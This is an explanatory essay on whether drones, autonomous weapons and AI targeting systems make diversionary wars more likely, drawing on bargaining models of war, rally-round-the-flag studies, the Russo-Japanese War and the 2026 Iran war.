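# Will AI-enabled low-casualty warfare make diversionary wars more likely?

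## What is the worry about low-casualty war?

A diversionary war is a war, or a smaller use of force, that a leader starts at least partly to improve a weak position at home. A government in trouble over strikes, a scandal or a bad economy attacks or provokes another country, hoping the public will unite against the foreigner or at least forget its grievances. Political scientists have studied the idea for more than half a century and still disagree about how often leaders act on it. Drones, autonomous weapons and AI targeting systems allow a country to attack while putting few of its own soldiers in danger, and some researchers worry that governments will therefore start more wars, including diversionary ones.

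### Russia in 1904

Russia's war with Japan, which began in February 1904, is one of the standard examples of a diversionary war. In the months before it, workers across Russia went on strike while the government negotiated with Japan over Manchuria and Korea. Vyacheslav von Plehve, the interior minister, was responsible for keeping order. When the war minister, Aleksey Kuropatkin, accused Plehve of favouring a war for adventurist reasons, Plehve supposedly replied that Russia needed "a short, victorious war to stem the tide of revolution."

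The evidence that Plehve said this is weak. WIST (2011), an online collection of quotations, lists four English versions of it, with a warning that it may be apocryphal. The remark appears in the memoirs of Sergei Witte, a fellow statesman and political rival of Plehve, published in 1921, after Witte's death. A contributor to the question-and-answer site Skeptics Stack Exchange traced it to a 1911 pamphlet that attacked Plehve and praised Witte, and that Witte may have commissioned. Plehve never had the chance to deny the remark, because a revolutionary killed him with a bomb in July 1904.

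The tsar's intentions are not much clearer. There is some evidence that Nicholas II and several advisers thought Japan was too weak to risk a war and wanted only to threaten one, and Japan attacked first. So this famous case of diversionary war rests largely on a rival's account of a private conversation. Leaders who go to war for their own benefit rarely admit it, so researchers usually have to infer the motive from the timing.

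What happened next is much better documented. Russia lost battle after battle, and roughly 43,000 to 71,000 Russians died of wounds or disease. Revolution broke out in January 1905, less than a year into the war. The letters and diaries quoted in The Insider's *A small victorious revolution* show loyal monarchists turning against the tsar one after another, and the police began to record peasants cursing the imperial family on a scale they had not seen before. In October 1905 Nicholas had to promise civil liberties and an elected parliament. He kept the throne until 1917, partly because an uncle had kept the elite Guards regiments out of the war, which left one of them available to put down the rising in Moscow.

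These monarchists complained mostly of humiliation, because the government had proved incompetent at the one thing that was supposed to justify it, and against an opponent that Russians had looked down on. They complained much less about the number of dead. Heavy casualties among a country's soldiers can ruin its leader, but so can defeat, and weapons that keep soldiers safe do not guarantee victory.

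### How a war could help a leader

Plehve, if the story is true, was hoping for a "rally round the flag" effect, a short-run rise in public approval of a leader during an international crisis or war. Americans' approval of George W. Bush, for example, rose steeply after the attacks of September 11, 2001. But the United States had been attacked, and it is less obvious that a leader can produce the same response by attacking another country.

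A leader may also go to war without expecting it to go well. Gambling for resurrection means taking a risky action, such as war, because one expects to lose office otherwise and so has little to lose. Suppose a president is almost certain to lose the next election. A war that goes badly would barely change the president's prospects, but one that goes well against the odds might keep the president in office. The war can therefore be a good bet for the president even if it is a terrible one for the country.

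Nicholas arguably made a gamble of this sort in 1905, when the war was already going badly. A Russian fleet was sailing from the Baltic to the Pacific, and historians later debated whether he should have stopped it at Saigon and kept it as a bargaining counter for the peace talks. Nicholas sent it on, and the Japanese navy destroyed most of it at Tsushima. Within days, people in St Petersburg society were predicting that the tsar would have to grant a constitution.

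### Whose casualties count

In this debate, a low-casualty war is one in which few of the attacker's own soldiers die, even if many enemy soldiers and civilians do. The definition is this narrow because the argument concerns what a leader's own public will punish, and the usual assumption is that people react most strongly to the deaths of their own country's soldiers.

A Russian drone attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on July 6, 2026 shows how an attack can kill people without putting a pilot at risk. *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026) reports that the drones flew beyond their operators' control and used AI to find their targets. Their developers had trained them to look for fuel canisters, and there were some near a petrol station. One drone miscalculated its path and exploded near people running for shelter, killing three of them, the youngest aged 19. Moffett calls it the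 first reported case of an autonomous weapon being used against civilians. The attack was a low-casualty method for Russia, but its war in Ukraine as a whole has killed a great many Russians.

Three technologies come up again and again in the discussion, and it is easy to run them together.

- A remotely piloted drone is an aircraft that a person flies from a distance, sometimes from another continent. The pilot decides when to fire.
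- An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The Israeli Harpy, an early example, circles over an area, looks for radars whose positions nobody knew before launch, and dives into them. Newer models can go after vehicles and people. In New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), a senior figure in the Ukrainian defence industry described a test two years earlier with drones set to destroy anything in a given area.
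- An AI targeting system is software that finds, ranks or proposes targets for people to approve. The weapon that then hits the target may be an ordinary missile or a bomb from a crewed aircraft.

In practice, the difference between the last two depends on how carefully people check what the software proposes. A speaker in PBS's *The hidden dangers of AI in modern warfare* defined targeting systems by their human oversight but questioned how much oversight there really is.

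Distance gives the attacker's soldiers most of their protection, and remotely piloted drones already provide that distance. Autonomy matters more where an enemy can jam the radio link, or where an army wants to use more drones than it has pilots. A targeting system doesn't protect anyone by itself, but it can make strikes from a distance faster and more numerous.

### The worry as a chain of claims

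The argument that such weapons will lead to more diversionary wars has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A leader in trouble at home can gain from starting a war.
2. The deaths of the country's own soldiers cost a leader support, and the prospect of those deaths stops some of these wars from starting.
3. Remote and AI weapons remove most of those deaths.
4. Diversionary wars therefore become more likely.

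The conclusion depends on all three premises. If wars do not help troubled leaders, a war with fewer casualties gives them no special reason to fight. If leaders never worried much about deaths on their own side, removing those deaths changes little. And if the enemy can kill the attacker's soldiers or citizens some other way, the weapons do not keep the attacker's casualties low.

Safer soldiers may make every kind of war easier to start, and most people who have warned about this are talking about war in general. But there is reason to expect a stronger effect on diversionary wars. A government that fights for territory has to weigh the land it gains against the lives it loses. A leader who fights for popularity hopes to gain public support but also loses it as soldiers die. Without those deaths, much of that loss disappears, at least on this account. Formal models of bargaining before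 a war can make the argument more exact.

### Who has put it forward

*AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) sets out the general worry at length. Its lead authors, neuroscientists at Harvard, wrote it for a machine-learning conference, hoping to get AI researchers' attention. They argue that replacing soldiers with machines reduces "the upfront human cost, and thus political cost, of waging offensive war," so a strong country can attack a weak one with less backlash at home. They also expect more small clashes between countries of similar strength, any of which could escalate.

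The authors deliberately assume that autonomous weapons will comply with basic military ethics and kill no more civilians than conventional forces do, which they acknowledge is optimistic. They argue that even then, better weapons do not solve the problem, because more capable machines let the attacker risk fewer soldiers. Total losses can also rise while losses per war fall. If the new weapons halved the deaths in an average war but governments started three times as many wars, total deaths would rise by half.

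They add two consequences that bear on whether the attacker's public would really be spared. A country that cannot kill the attacker's soldiers on the battlefield may turn to terrorism or assassination instead. And with few soldiers present, journalists and legislators would find it harder to learn what is happening, so a war could go badly, or involve war crimes, without the public hearing much about it. Their argument leads directly to a rather uncomfortable recommendation, that armies should keep a significant number of human beings on the battlefield.

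Armed forces seem likely to move at least some way in this direction. Simmons-Edler and colleagues cite official plans to take soldiers out of direct combat roles, including the Pentagon's Replicator programme, which aimed to field thousands of cheap uncrewed systems within two years, and Chinese and Russian targets of 2028 to 2030 for starting large-scale automation. Their argument that fewer deaths would lead to more wars is weaker, because their position paper largely assumes that the fear of losing soldiers restrains governments. They also do not address diversionary motives specifically, so the first premise in the list above needs another source.

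Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist whose neural network research underlies much of today's AI, has made a similar point. According to NextShark's *‘Godfather of AI’ warns of AI’s dangers*, Hinton told students that lethal autonomous weapons would remove "one of the main barriers to rich powerful countries just invading little countries." Hinton's example was Grenada, which the United States invaded in 1983. Hinton has long called for an international ban on these weapons. But according to Çıtak (2026), *Geoffrey Hinton rethinks AI’s role in warfare after Ukraine conflict*, Hinton told NBC News in June 2026 that the matter was "more complicated than I used to think", because drones, including AI-enabled ones, had done so much to help Ukraine defend itself.

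### The main doubts

There are doubts about every step. Rally effects may be too small or too brief to be worth a war, and the US-Israeli war on Iran that began in February 2026 is a recent test case. Statistical studies disagree about whether leaders in trouble start more conflicts, and on one rival theory leaders are most likely to fight when they are popular, because they then have the most freedom to act. Other governments may notice that a leader has reason to want a war and avoid providing an excuse. The public may care more about whether the war succeeds than about how many soldiers die. A war with almost no losses for the attacker may also impress almost nobody, which would make it a poor diversion. An AI-fought war could still hurt the leader who starts it through financial costs, retaliation or escalation, even if no soldier is in danger. Legislatures, courts or allies might restrain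 a leader where casualties no longer do. Cheap drones help defenders as well as attackers, so even belligerent countries may hesitate to invade a small neighbour that has them, as DeepLearning.AI, a company that teaches AI, pointed out in *Autonomous Systems Wage War*.

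## How could safer soldiers lead to more diversionary wars?

War destroys things that both sides would rather keep, so if two governments can roughly foresee how a war would end, they should be able to agree on something close to that ending without fighting. Political scientists call this the bargaining model of war. It makes the worry about safer soldiers precise because it puts the losses from war and the leader's popularity on the same scale.

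### Why a peaceful deal usually exists

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational states ever fight. He argued that even if each side expects to gain more than it loses, which was a common explanation for war, both would do better by settling beforehand and avoiding the losses of fighting. An explanation of war therefore has to show what stops them from settling.

In Fearon's example, two players can agree on how to split $100 or fight over it. If they fight, each pays $20 and has an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each on average, so neither should accept less. Any split that gives each player between $31 and $69 leaves both better off than a fight.

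The general version has two states, A and B, dividing a prize worth 1, such as territory. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p, and the war's cost is a for A and b for B. A expects p − a from fighting, so it prefers any larger share to war. B expects 1 − p − b, so it prefers peace as long as A's share is below p + b. Both sides therefore prefer a peaceful deal to war if A's share is between p − a and p + b. This bargaining range has a width of a + b, the total cost of the war.

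Fearon's argument needs three assumptions. First, there is some true probability of victory, even if the two governments estimate it differently. Second, leaders do not enjoy gambling for its own sake. Third, the prize can be divided, or one side can make up the difference with money or a concession on something else. The Franco-Prussian War was set off by a dispute over the Spanish throne, which looked hard to divide, but Fearon remarks that probably nobody thought of having the two candidates take turns.

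Fearon gives two main reasons why states fight even when a bargaining range exists. A government may have private information about its strength or resolve and a motive to bluff about it. Or one side may have reason to break the deal later, so the other cannot rely on it. Lake and Wan (2025) trace the model to the economist Ronald Coase's 1960 conditions for efficient bargaining: a framework of legal liability, perfect information and no transaction costs. Governments in a crisis rarely meet all three conditions.

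Fearon also treats each state as a single actor that both bears the burdens of a war and enjoys its benefits. In a footnote, he sets aside cases where leaders enjoy the benefits while soldiers and citizens bear the burdens, although he thought such cases "very important empirically". Davis's paper on the subject, *War as a Redistributive Problem*, opens by quoting Immanuel Kant, who wrote in 1795 that a ruler who gives up none of his dinners, hunts or country houses may "resolve on war as on a pleasure party".

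### A leader who profits from fighting

Suppose that A's leader gets a private benefit R from fighting, such as a better chance of staying in office, measured in the same units as the prize. War is now worth p − a + R to the leader, who will refuse any smaller share. B's position has not changed, and it will still give up to p + b. So a deal exists only if

p − a + R ≤ p + b, which simplifies to R ≤ a + b.

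The leader prefers war to every deal that B would offer when the private benefit of war is larger than the damage it would do to both countries together. This doesn't depend on the probability of winning and depends little on the importance of the dispute, so it can happen over a trivial quarrel.

In Fearon's version, a less harmful war narrows the bargaining range but cannot close it, because a + b stays above zero as long as fighting hurts anybody. If the leader benefits privately from war, a less harmful war can close the range. The invented numbers below show how, where A has an even chance of winning (p = 0.5) in each row.

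| Situation | a | b | R | Least A's leader accepts | Most B gives | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers at risk | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.58 | 0.65 | Deal possible |
| Soldiers safe | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.66 | 0.65 | War |
| Soldiers safe, smaller rally | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.65 | Deal possible |
| Soldiers safe, target retaliates | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.65 | Deal possible |
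| Soldiers safe, more damage to target | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.66 | 0.70 | Deal possible |

When soldiers are at risk, only a leader whose private benefit (R) is above 0.25 would refuse every deal. Safer soldiers lower that threshold to 0.17. This changes the outcome only for leaders with R between 0.17 and 0.25, since those below that range would keep the peace anyway and those above it would fight anyway.

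The last three rows show that small changes can restore peace. A weaker rally is enough, and so is modest retaliation. The retaliation does not have to kill soldiers, because a missile strike on a city, sabotage or a rise in the price of oil would also raise a. More damage to the target can restore peace too, but it does so by making B fear the war more and give up more to avoid it. AI targeting could plausibly lower the attacker's costs and raise the target's at the same time. If a fell by 0.08 and b rose by 0.08, the bargaining range would be as wide as before, but the least A's leader would accept would rise from 0.58 to 0.66.

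So safer soldiers can leave the target worse off even when no war happens. The leader with the smaller rally, R = 0.12, would accept 0.52 when soldiers are at risk but demands at least 0.60 once they are safe. B then has to concede at least 0.08 more, although a count of wars would show no effect.

B may also run out of things to concede. Suppose A is strong enough to win 95 times out of 100, and again let R be 0.12. A's leader would accept 0.97 of the prize if soldiers were at risk, but would want 1.05 if they were safe, which is more than the whole prize. B would have to add money or give way on some other matter, and a small country may have nothing to add. This version of the example is closest to Hinton's worry about rich countries invading small ones.

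### Two complications

The example assumes that the leader gains R from fighting, win or lose. If voters reward only victory, the expected benefit is pR. At even odds, that cuts the benefit from 0.18 to 0.09, and a deal remains possible even with safe soldiers. For the leader to prefer war at a = 0.02, A would need a chance of winning above 94%. In the victory-only case, better weapons matter partly because they make victory more likely, and a leader looking for a diversion has good reason to choose a weak opponent.

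The example also assumes that B has full information, but a leader's desperation is hard to judge from abroad. If B believes that R is only 0.05 in the first row, where soldiers are at risk and a deal exists, it will calculate that 0.45 is enough to satisfy A, offer 0.46 and get a war. A's leader could say that R is larger, but B has reason to doubt it, because any leader would get a better offer by convincing B that R is large. This is Fearon's problem of private information, applied to the leader's political troubles.

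Cheap weapons may make it harder for leaders to show that they are willing to fight. Sterbenz and Trager argue in *Autonomous Weapons and Coercive Threats* that credible signals in a crisis will still require expensive traditional means, including deliberately putting soldiers and civilians at risk. Sending drones is weak evidence that a leader would go on to fight a war with heavy losses, and a target that misreads the threat may refuse a deal it would otherwise have taken.

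### Leaders who share the gains but not the losses

Jackson and Morelli's *Political Bias and War* (2007) instead models the leader's private interest as political bias, which is the leader's share of the gains from war divided by the leader's share of what the country has at risk. A leader with a bias of 1 sees the war as the country as a whole does. A bias above 1 may come from money or personal power, or from voters sometimes re-electing a leader more readily in wartime. The bias can also fall below 1, for instance if a leader expects to lose office after a defeat.

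They prove that two unbiased leaders can always find a payment that prevents war, provided that the side receiving it can commit to peace. If the bias is strong enough, no payment works. In one of their examples, two countries each have wealth of 100 and an even chance of winning. A war costs each a tenth of its wealth, and the winner takes 40% of the loser's. If one leader has a bias of 3 and the other is unbiased, the unbiased country pays 10 and there is no war. If both have a bias of 3, war is unavoidable.

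If safer soldiers halve the attacker's cost in this example from 10 to 5 and the target's cost stays the same, the biased leader wants a payment of about 11.7. The target will still pay no more than 10, so they fight. Jackson and Morelli give both countries the same proportional cost. If both costs halve, the gap is wider because the target will pay only 5. The argument therefore holds in a model with a quite different structure, at least for a leader this biased.

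The main difference is what the leader gets from peace. Jackson and Morelli assume that a biased leader takes the same large share of a peaceful payment as of the spoils of war, so a belligerent leader can profit by threatening and then settling. In the worked example above, R comes only from fighting, so the leader is harder to buy off. Which assumption is more realistic probably depends on whether a concession impresses voters as much as a war does. If it does, a leader in trouble has more reason to seek concessions through threats instead of fighting.

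Jackson and Morelli also consider cases where payments between countries change how strong each one is, which matters when promises can't be enforced. In another example, a payment of 10 raises the aggressor's chance of winning from a half to three quarters, and the aggressor attacks anyway, while a payment of 8 barely changes the odds and keeps the peace. Safer soldiers allow a leader to demand larger concessions, which could themselves cause a war.

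Citizens may also want a leader who is biased towards war, because such a leader extracts payments from other countries. If the bias is not too strong, the citizens receive these payments without having to fight. *Bargaining with a biased autocrat* later extends the model to leaders who stay in power for a long time. In this version, countries always select a leader biased towards war when they can choose, and wars sometimes break out only after a substantial delay.

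Davis doubts that bias is enough to cause a war. Suppose a war would enrich arms makers and hurt soldiers, and the government cares much more about the arms makers. Peace would still leave more value to share, so the government could accept a peaceful deal and use the savings to compensate the arms makers. This holds however much more influence the arms makers have than the soldiers. In Davis's model, unequal influence leads to war only when moving value between domestic groups wastes some of it, for example through the costs of taxation or political embarrassment.

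This is a good objection to the simple story about war profiteers, but it seems weaker against diversionary war. The leader wants to stay in office, and nobody can easily offer that in return for keeping the peace. Voters might be better off promising to re-elect an unpopular president in exchange for not starting a war, but they have no way to make that promise, and the president couldn't hold them to it.

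Other researchers have put diversionary motives directly into formal models. Ahmer Tarar, a political scientist, has worked on unifying diversionary theory with the bargaining approach, according to his Bush School faculty profile, *Ahmer Tarar*. As in the worked example, the two are hard to combine because a leader's wish for a war does not explain the war unless we can also explain why the other side doesn't make enough concessions to prevent it. Gent (2009), in *Scapegoating Strategically*, built a model in which neither state is fully informed about the other and leaders need domestic support to stay in office. In this model, diversionary incentives in the attacking state lead to more wars.

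In *Diversionary Incentives, Rally Effects, and Crisis Bargaining*, Arena and Bak (2015) reach the less familiar conclusion that a leader with diversionary incentives is, if anything, more likely to be the target of a dispute than to start one. This result holds in their model only under restrictive conditions, and they add that diversionary incentives "may not be very useful" for understanding conflict at all. Similar models can therefore disagree even about which side starts a dispute, depending on their assumptions.

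### Prolonging a war that is going badly

Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, use "gambling for resurrection" more narrowly than the many people who apply it to any desperate war. They assume that a head of state knows far more than the public about a foreign intervention. Voters cannot tell whether the decision to fight was sensible at the time, so they have to judge the leader by how the war turns out.

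Removing leaders who lose wars deters reckless leaders, but it also punishes some who decided well and were unlucky. If ending the war means certain removal, a leader who is losing may keep fighting in the hope of a reversal, even when a well-informed public would stop. Nicholas II's decision in 1905 to send the fleet on to Tsushima fits this pattern better than it fits diversionary war, because the Russo-Japanese War was already more than a year old.

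Here the leader benefits privately from continuing a war, and that benefit arises because voters restrain leaders by threatening to remove them from office. Fearon assumed that leaders dislike such gambles. He compared the exceptions to compulsive gamblers and thought there had been few, with Hitler as a possible case. But a leader who will lose office anyway might take the risk even without a taste for gambling.

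Safer soldiers could matter at this stage too. Suppose that staying in office is worth 0.30 to the leader and that fighting on gives a one-in-five chance of it, so the gamble is worth 0.06. If the harm to the leader from more fighting is 0.10, the leader will stop, but if safer soldiers reduce it to 0.02, the leader will carry on. In that case, the new weapons would make wars longer but not necessarily more frequent. Voters would also find it harder to judge the result if, as Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect, the public hears little about a war with few soldiers present.

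### A game about autonomous weapons

RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026) applies a formal model to autonomous weapons themselves. It is a doctoral dissertation that the author submitted in August 2023 and RAND, an American policy research institute, published in July 2026. The game is a confrontation between major powers over a third country, and in it better autonomous weapons may make war more likely in three ways:

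1. They improve the attacker's prospects of success.
2. They lower the economic costs of war.
3. They increase the political benefits of fighting.

None of these effects is guaranteed, and each only slightly increases a US competitor's incentive to use force against the third country.

The second and third correspond to a lower a and a higher R in the worked example. The first has no counterpart in the simplest version, because there a higher p improves A's terms without closing the bargaining range. It matters, though, if voters reward only victory or if a strong attacker wants more than the target can give. The third seems the most speculative, and the same author's survey of Russians found that robots had no significant effect on support for an intervention.

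Unlike the example, the RAND game includes a powerful outsider who may come to the third country's defence. The author therefore advises the United States to deter a competitor by developing technology that improves its chances of winning and lowers its cost of mobilising, because these make its commitment to intervene more credible. The author does not recommend concentrating on lowering the cost of fighting itself. A defender that can arrive quickly and win may prevent a war that would otherwise have happened, so a weapon that makes war less costly for a country does not necessarily make the world more dangerous.

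### What the models cannot settle

The worked example changes a but not R, though the two may be connected. Part of a rally may come from shared danger, and a public with no soldiers to worry about may not rally much. If making soldiers safe reduced a from 0.10 to 0.02 and also reduced R from 0.18 to 0.16, A's leader would accept 0.64 and peace would hold. The bargaining range shrinks only if the cost, a, falls by more than the private benefit, R. Gartzke (2019), in *Blood and robots*, raises a related question about remotely piloted vehicles, which the algebra does not settle, of whether conflict will become "costless" in human terms or the logic of war will still require human sacrifice.

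It is also unclear how much of the cost of war ever came from soldiers' deaths. That cost also includes money, lost trade, retaliation and any political damage to the leader. The models take these quantities as given, so they can show that a fall in costs could tip some crises into war, but not how many crises are close enough to war for that to happen.

Fearon's conditions also do little to explain any particular war. According to *War Is in the Error Term*, a critique of his approach, they are necessary for war but not sufficient, and explaining an individual war is like explaining why a coin landed heads. If that is right, a crisis with a narrow bargaining range will often end peacefully, and one with a wide range will sometimes end in war. Researchers would have to look for the effect of safer soldiers in how often conflict occurs across many leaders and crises.

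## Does starting a war win a leader support?

A leader in trouble at home who starts a war hopes, above all, to become more popular. In the bargaining model, that gain in popularity is the main part of the private benefit, R. Researchers have measured it many times, mostly for American presidents, by comparing approval ratings shortly before and after an international crisis.

The American political scientist John Mueller began this line of work in 1970. He counted an event as a rally point if it was international, directly involved the United States and particularly the president, and was "specific, dramatic, and sharply focused". According to Murray (2017), in *The “Rally-'Round-the-Flag” Phenomenon and the Diversionary Use of Force*, Mueller thought that presidents generally become less popular over time and that rallies temporarily interrupt the decline. Mueller found that a long war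 makes the decline steeper.

### The famous rallies

*War with No Rally-Round-the-Flag* (Ramsay and Gallagher, 2026) gives the usual examples of jumps in a US president's approval. Jimmy Carter's approval rose by 26 points after Iranians seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, George H. W. Bush's by 30 points with the quick victory over Iraq in 1991, and George W. Bush's by 39 points, to 90%, after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

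Two of the three rallies disappeared within about a year. Carter's approval was back at its old level by November 1980, when he lost the presidential election. The elder Bush's approval fell from 89% in February 1991 to 61% that October, and he lost in 1992. The younger Bush kept more of his gain, with 68% still approving in November 2002.

None of these presidents started an unprovoked war. Iranians took the hostages, al-Qaeda attacked New York and Washington, and Iraq had invaded Kuwait months before American forces drove it out. The Gulf War comes closest to what a leader seeking a diversion would want, because George H. W. Bush chose to fight it, but he was responding to Iraq's aggression and had a large coalition behind him.

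### The average rally is small

Early researchers estimated that a crisis typically raised a president's approval by 5 to 7 points. But they had mostly studied well-known events, and a crisis may be well known partly because the public reacted strongly to it. When later researchers used complete lists of crises compiled by others, most of the effect disappeared.

Lian and Oneal (1993) studied every major American military deployment between 1950 and 1984 that did not involve combat. On average, the president's approval rating did not change, and even the well-publicised deployments raised it by only 2 or 3 points. Oneal and Bryan (1995) included crises with fighting and found an average gain of 1.4 points across 41 cases.

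*Patriotism or Opinion Leadership?* (Baker and Oneal, 2001), the largest of these American studies, covers all 193 militarised disputes that involved the United States between 1933 and 1992. A militarised dispute is any threat, display or use of force between states, so most are minor. The average rally was too small to distinguish from chance. The rally was about 3.5 points for disputes that came during a crisis but not during an ongoing war. Murray quotes Baker and Oneal's conclusion that a president should not expect more than 5 points even in the best circumstances, which they thought too little to tempt presidents into acting irresponsibly.

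Two of their other results are more encouraging for a leader who wants a diversion. Rallies were larger when the United States had started the dispute and wanted to change the status quo. They were also consistently large when the president took the country into a full-scale war, but this happened in only 2% of cases, or about four wars.

Outside the United States, the average effect of a dispute on a leader's support may even be negative. *Natural Experiments of the Rally 'Round the Flag Effects Using Worldwide Surveys* (Seo and Horiuchi, 2024) used 34,118 survey responses to estimate how 46 disputes affected leaders' approval in 27 countries. It was a natural experiment, meaning that events outside the researchers' control created the groups being compared. The disputes reduced support for leaders on average, although the backlash was weaker in some circumstances.

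These averages do not rule out diversionary war, because a leader can wait for a weak and unpopular enemy. But leaders who expected a bad reaction presumably stayed out of many disputes, so if anything the averages should overstate what a randomly chosen leader would gain by fighting. They are still close to zero, which suggests that leaders either misjudge the public or use force for other reasons.

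### Why people rally at all

One of the two main explanations, the patriotic reflex, is that a foreign threat makes people think of themselves more as members of the nation than of a party, so they support the president as the nation's symbol.

On the second, the public is reacting to what politicians say. The political scientist Richard Brody developed this account, which goes roughly as follows:

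1. A crisis breaks suddenly, and the president has most of the information about it.
2. Opposition leaders keep quiet or offer vague support.
3. Reporters usually cover arguments between officials. With no argument to cover, they mostly pass on the government's version.
4. Some voters who normally hear their own party criticise the president stop hearing it, and begin to approve.

If the opposition keeps criticising, there is no rally, and approval may even fall. Brody pointed to two very similar events, North Korea's seizure of an American ship and its crew in 1968 and Cambodia's seizure of another in 1975. The president's approval fell after the first and jumped after the second, although a patriotic reflex should have raised it both times. Baker and Oneal also found rallies more likely when both parties supported the policy and the White House made statements about it.

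Patriotism explains the biggest rallies better than a lack of criticism of the president does. Suzanne Parker found in 1995 that Americans became more positive about Congress, the government in general and even the economy during the Gulf War. A lack of criticism of the president would not obviously make people like Congress more. After September 11, many researchers combined the two explanations, arguing that patriotism starts a large rally and the return of party criticism ends it.

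Polarisation limits a rally on either account. *The Constituent Foundations of the Rally-Round-the-Flag Phenomenon* (Baum, 2002) studied all major American uses of force from 1953 to 1998 and argued that the people closest to the line between approving and disapproving are the most likely to change sides. People who already approve cannot rally, and people who detest the president are unlikely to. An earlier study of one use of force under Bill Clinton found Democrats the most likely to rally, which Baum considers consistent with this argument. In a polarised country, most of the president's own party already approves and most of the other party is unlikely to change sides, so few people are left to win over.

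Patriotism can presumably still overcome partisan hostility if the threat is serious enough. But the opposition silence that Brody described is less likely when opposition politicians' own voters want them to attack the president, because they have less reason to hold back.

Michael Colaresi argued in 2007 that the public is less likely to rally if it has reason to suspect a president of creating a crisis for personal benefit, for example because the president is losing popularity, is caught up in a scandal or faces an election. If Colaresi is right, a rally is least likely in these conditions, which are also the ones in which a leader would gain the most from a diversion.

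### Can a war rally people if few of their soldiers die?

Murray thinks a leader who wants to win support by using force has two poor options. Small operations are manageable but bring small, unreliable gains in support. A full-scale war brings a larger gain but is hard to control and can ruin the leader later. Drones and AI weapons seem to offer a third option, a war big enough to dominate the news in which hardly any of the country's own soldiers die.

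Past rallies do not seem to have depended on military deaths. Kennedy's approval rose from 61% to 74% after the Cuban missile crisis, in which almost no Americans died. About 150 Americans died in battle in the Gulf War, and that rally was more than twice as large. Both cases involved a danger or a victory that most of the country cared about. Brian Lai and Dan Reiter, who studied British rallies from 1948 to 2001, found them most likely when the national interest faced an intense and direct threat.

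This is a problem for the leader of a strong country, because the enemies that are safest to attack are also the least frightening. If a target can barely hit back, few people will feel that the nation is in danger. A retaliatory air strike may drop out of the news and be forgotten within days.

A nearly bloodless operation can raise a leader's approval if the public wants what it achieves. Vladimir Putin's approval rose by about 10 points, to 72%, after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 with very little fighting. But many Russians thought Crimea was rightly theirs, and state-controlled television kept them from hearing much criticism. In the United States, Barack Obama's approval rose from 45% to 53% after the raid that killed Osama bin Laden in 2011, but was back at 45% by mid-July. Joe Biden's rose from 38% to 44% after a drone strike killed another al-Qaeda leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, in 2022,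 although other things may have helped him that summer.

Little research relates the size of a rally directly to casualties. In ten countries between 1990 and 2014, governing parties tended to gain support early in interventions in which soldiers died, and voters began to punish them only after about four and a half years. Gal Ariely found in 2016 that national pride is higher in countries that suffer terrorism or casualties from external conflicts. This fits the idea that shared danger draws people together, but the countries compared may differ in many other ways. These results suggest that a modest number of deaths does not prevent a rally at the start, but neither shows that a war without casualties would produce a smaller rally.

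Whether a war wins support also depends on what the leader is trying to achieve. In 2017, Kyle Haynes distinguished two purposes of diversionary conflict: demonising an enemy and demonstrating competence. To demonise an enemy, a leader needs one whom people already dislike and enough coverage to keep them angry, and low-casualty weapons don't prevent that. A war demonstrates competence only if it is hard enough for success to be impressive.

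Voters learn little about a leader's competence from an easy victory, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose voters think their president is equally likely to be competent or incompetent. In an easy operation, a competent president succeeds 95 times out of 100 and an incompetent one 90 times, so a success should raise voters' estimate of the chance that the president is competent only from 50% to 51%. In a hard operation, a competent president succeeds 60 times out of 100 and an incompetent one 20 times, so a success should raise the estimate to 75%. A failure should lower it to 33% in either case. A leader who picks the easy operation will therefore very probably succeed, but will gain almost nothing from success and could lose as much from failure as in the hard operation. Weapons that make more operations easy would make it harder for leaders to demonstrate competence by fighting.

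### The 2026 Iran war

The war on Iran is the closest thing so far to a real test. It was a full-scale war that dominated the news, and the United States fought it mostly from the air, with the help of AI targeting.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, with hundreds of air strikes that killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, among others. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at American bases and allies in the region, and it blocked the Strait of Hormuz, a main route for the world's oil. A two-week ceasefire began on April 8. Talks in Islamabad failed within days and the United States blockaded Iran's ports, but on April 21 the United States extended the ceasefire indefinitely. The two governments signed a memorandum to end the war on June 17. The ceasefire collapsed on July 8 after Iran attacked commercial ships in the strait, and both sides resumed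 strikes. In September the Houthis, Iran's allies in Yemen, launched an offensive. By early December the crisis in the strait continued, and the United States was leading a campaign to isolate Iran economically.

By October 30 the Pentagon had recorded 23 American military deaths (Frank, 2026, *Iran war US military death toll rises to 23*). Enemy fire killed 11 of them, and the other 12 included six airmen whose refuelling tanker crashed in Iraq in March. The Pentagon attributes 15 deaths to the first phase of the war and eight to the period since July 7. By the lowest estimate, more than 3,300 people had died in Iran.

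The war was therefore low-casualty for the United States, but not safe. Enemy fire wounded 865 Americans, more than half of them after July 7. ABC7 Los Angeles' *16 US service members have died in the Iran war* (2026) points out that troops don't have to be on the ground in the enemy's country to be in danger. US forces across the Middle East were within range of Iran's missiles and drones.

Even a number this small was hard to count. ABC News' *Pentagon lowers count of Iran war dead and wounded* (2026) reported that the Pentagon's public database lowered its totals in July. In September the Washington Post reported that the official count, then 18, may have left out at least four people. The Pentagon later revised the count, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US updates count of service members killed in Operation Epic Fury*. Simmons-Edler and colleagues fear that such wars will go largely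 unreported. That was only partly true here, because journalists found the discrepancies, though in one case only after months of war.

Donald Trump's approval did not rise after the war began. In the New York Times average it was 41% just before the war and 39% by April 7. It stayed flat for several months and began to fall again in late July, after the renewed strikes killed several Americans. By mid-August it was five points below its pre-war level. In *Why Trump hasn't received a "rally around the flag" approval bump*, the pollster G. Elliott Morris put approval at 39 to 40%, unchanged since the first strikes, and judged that Trump met none of the five conditions that past presidents had needed for a rally.

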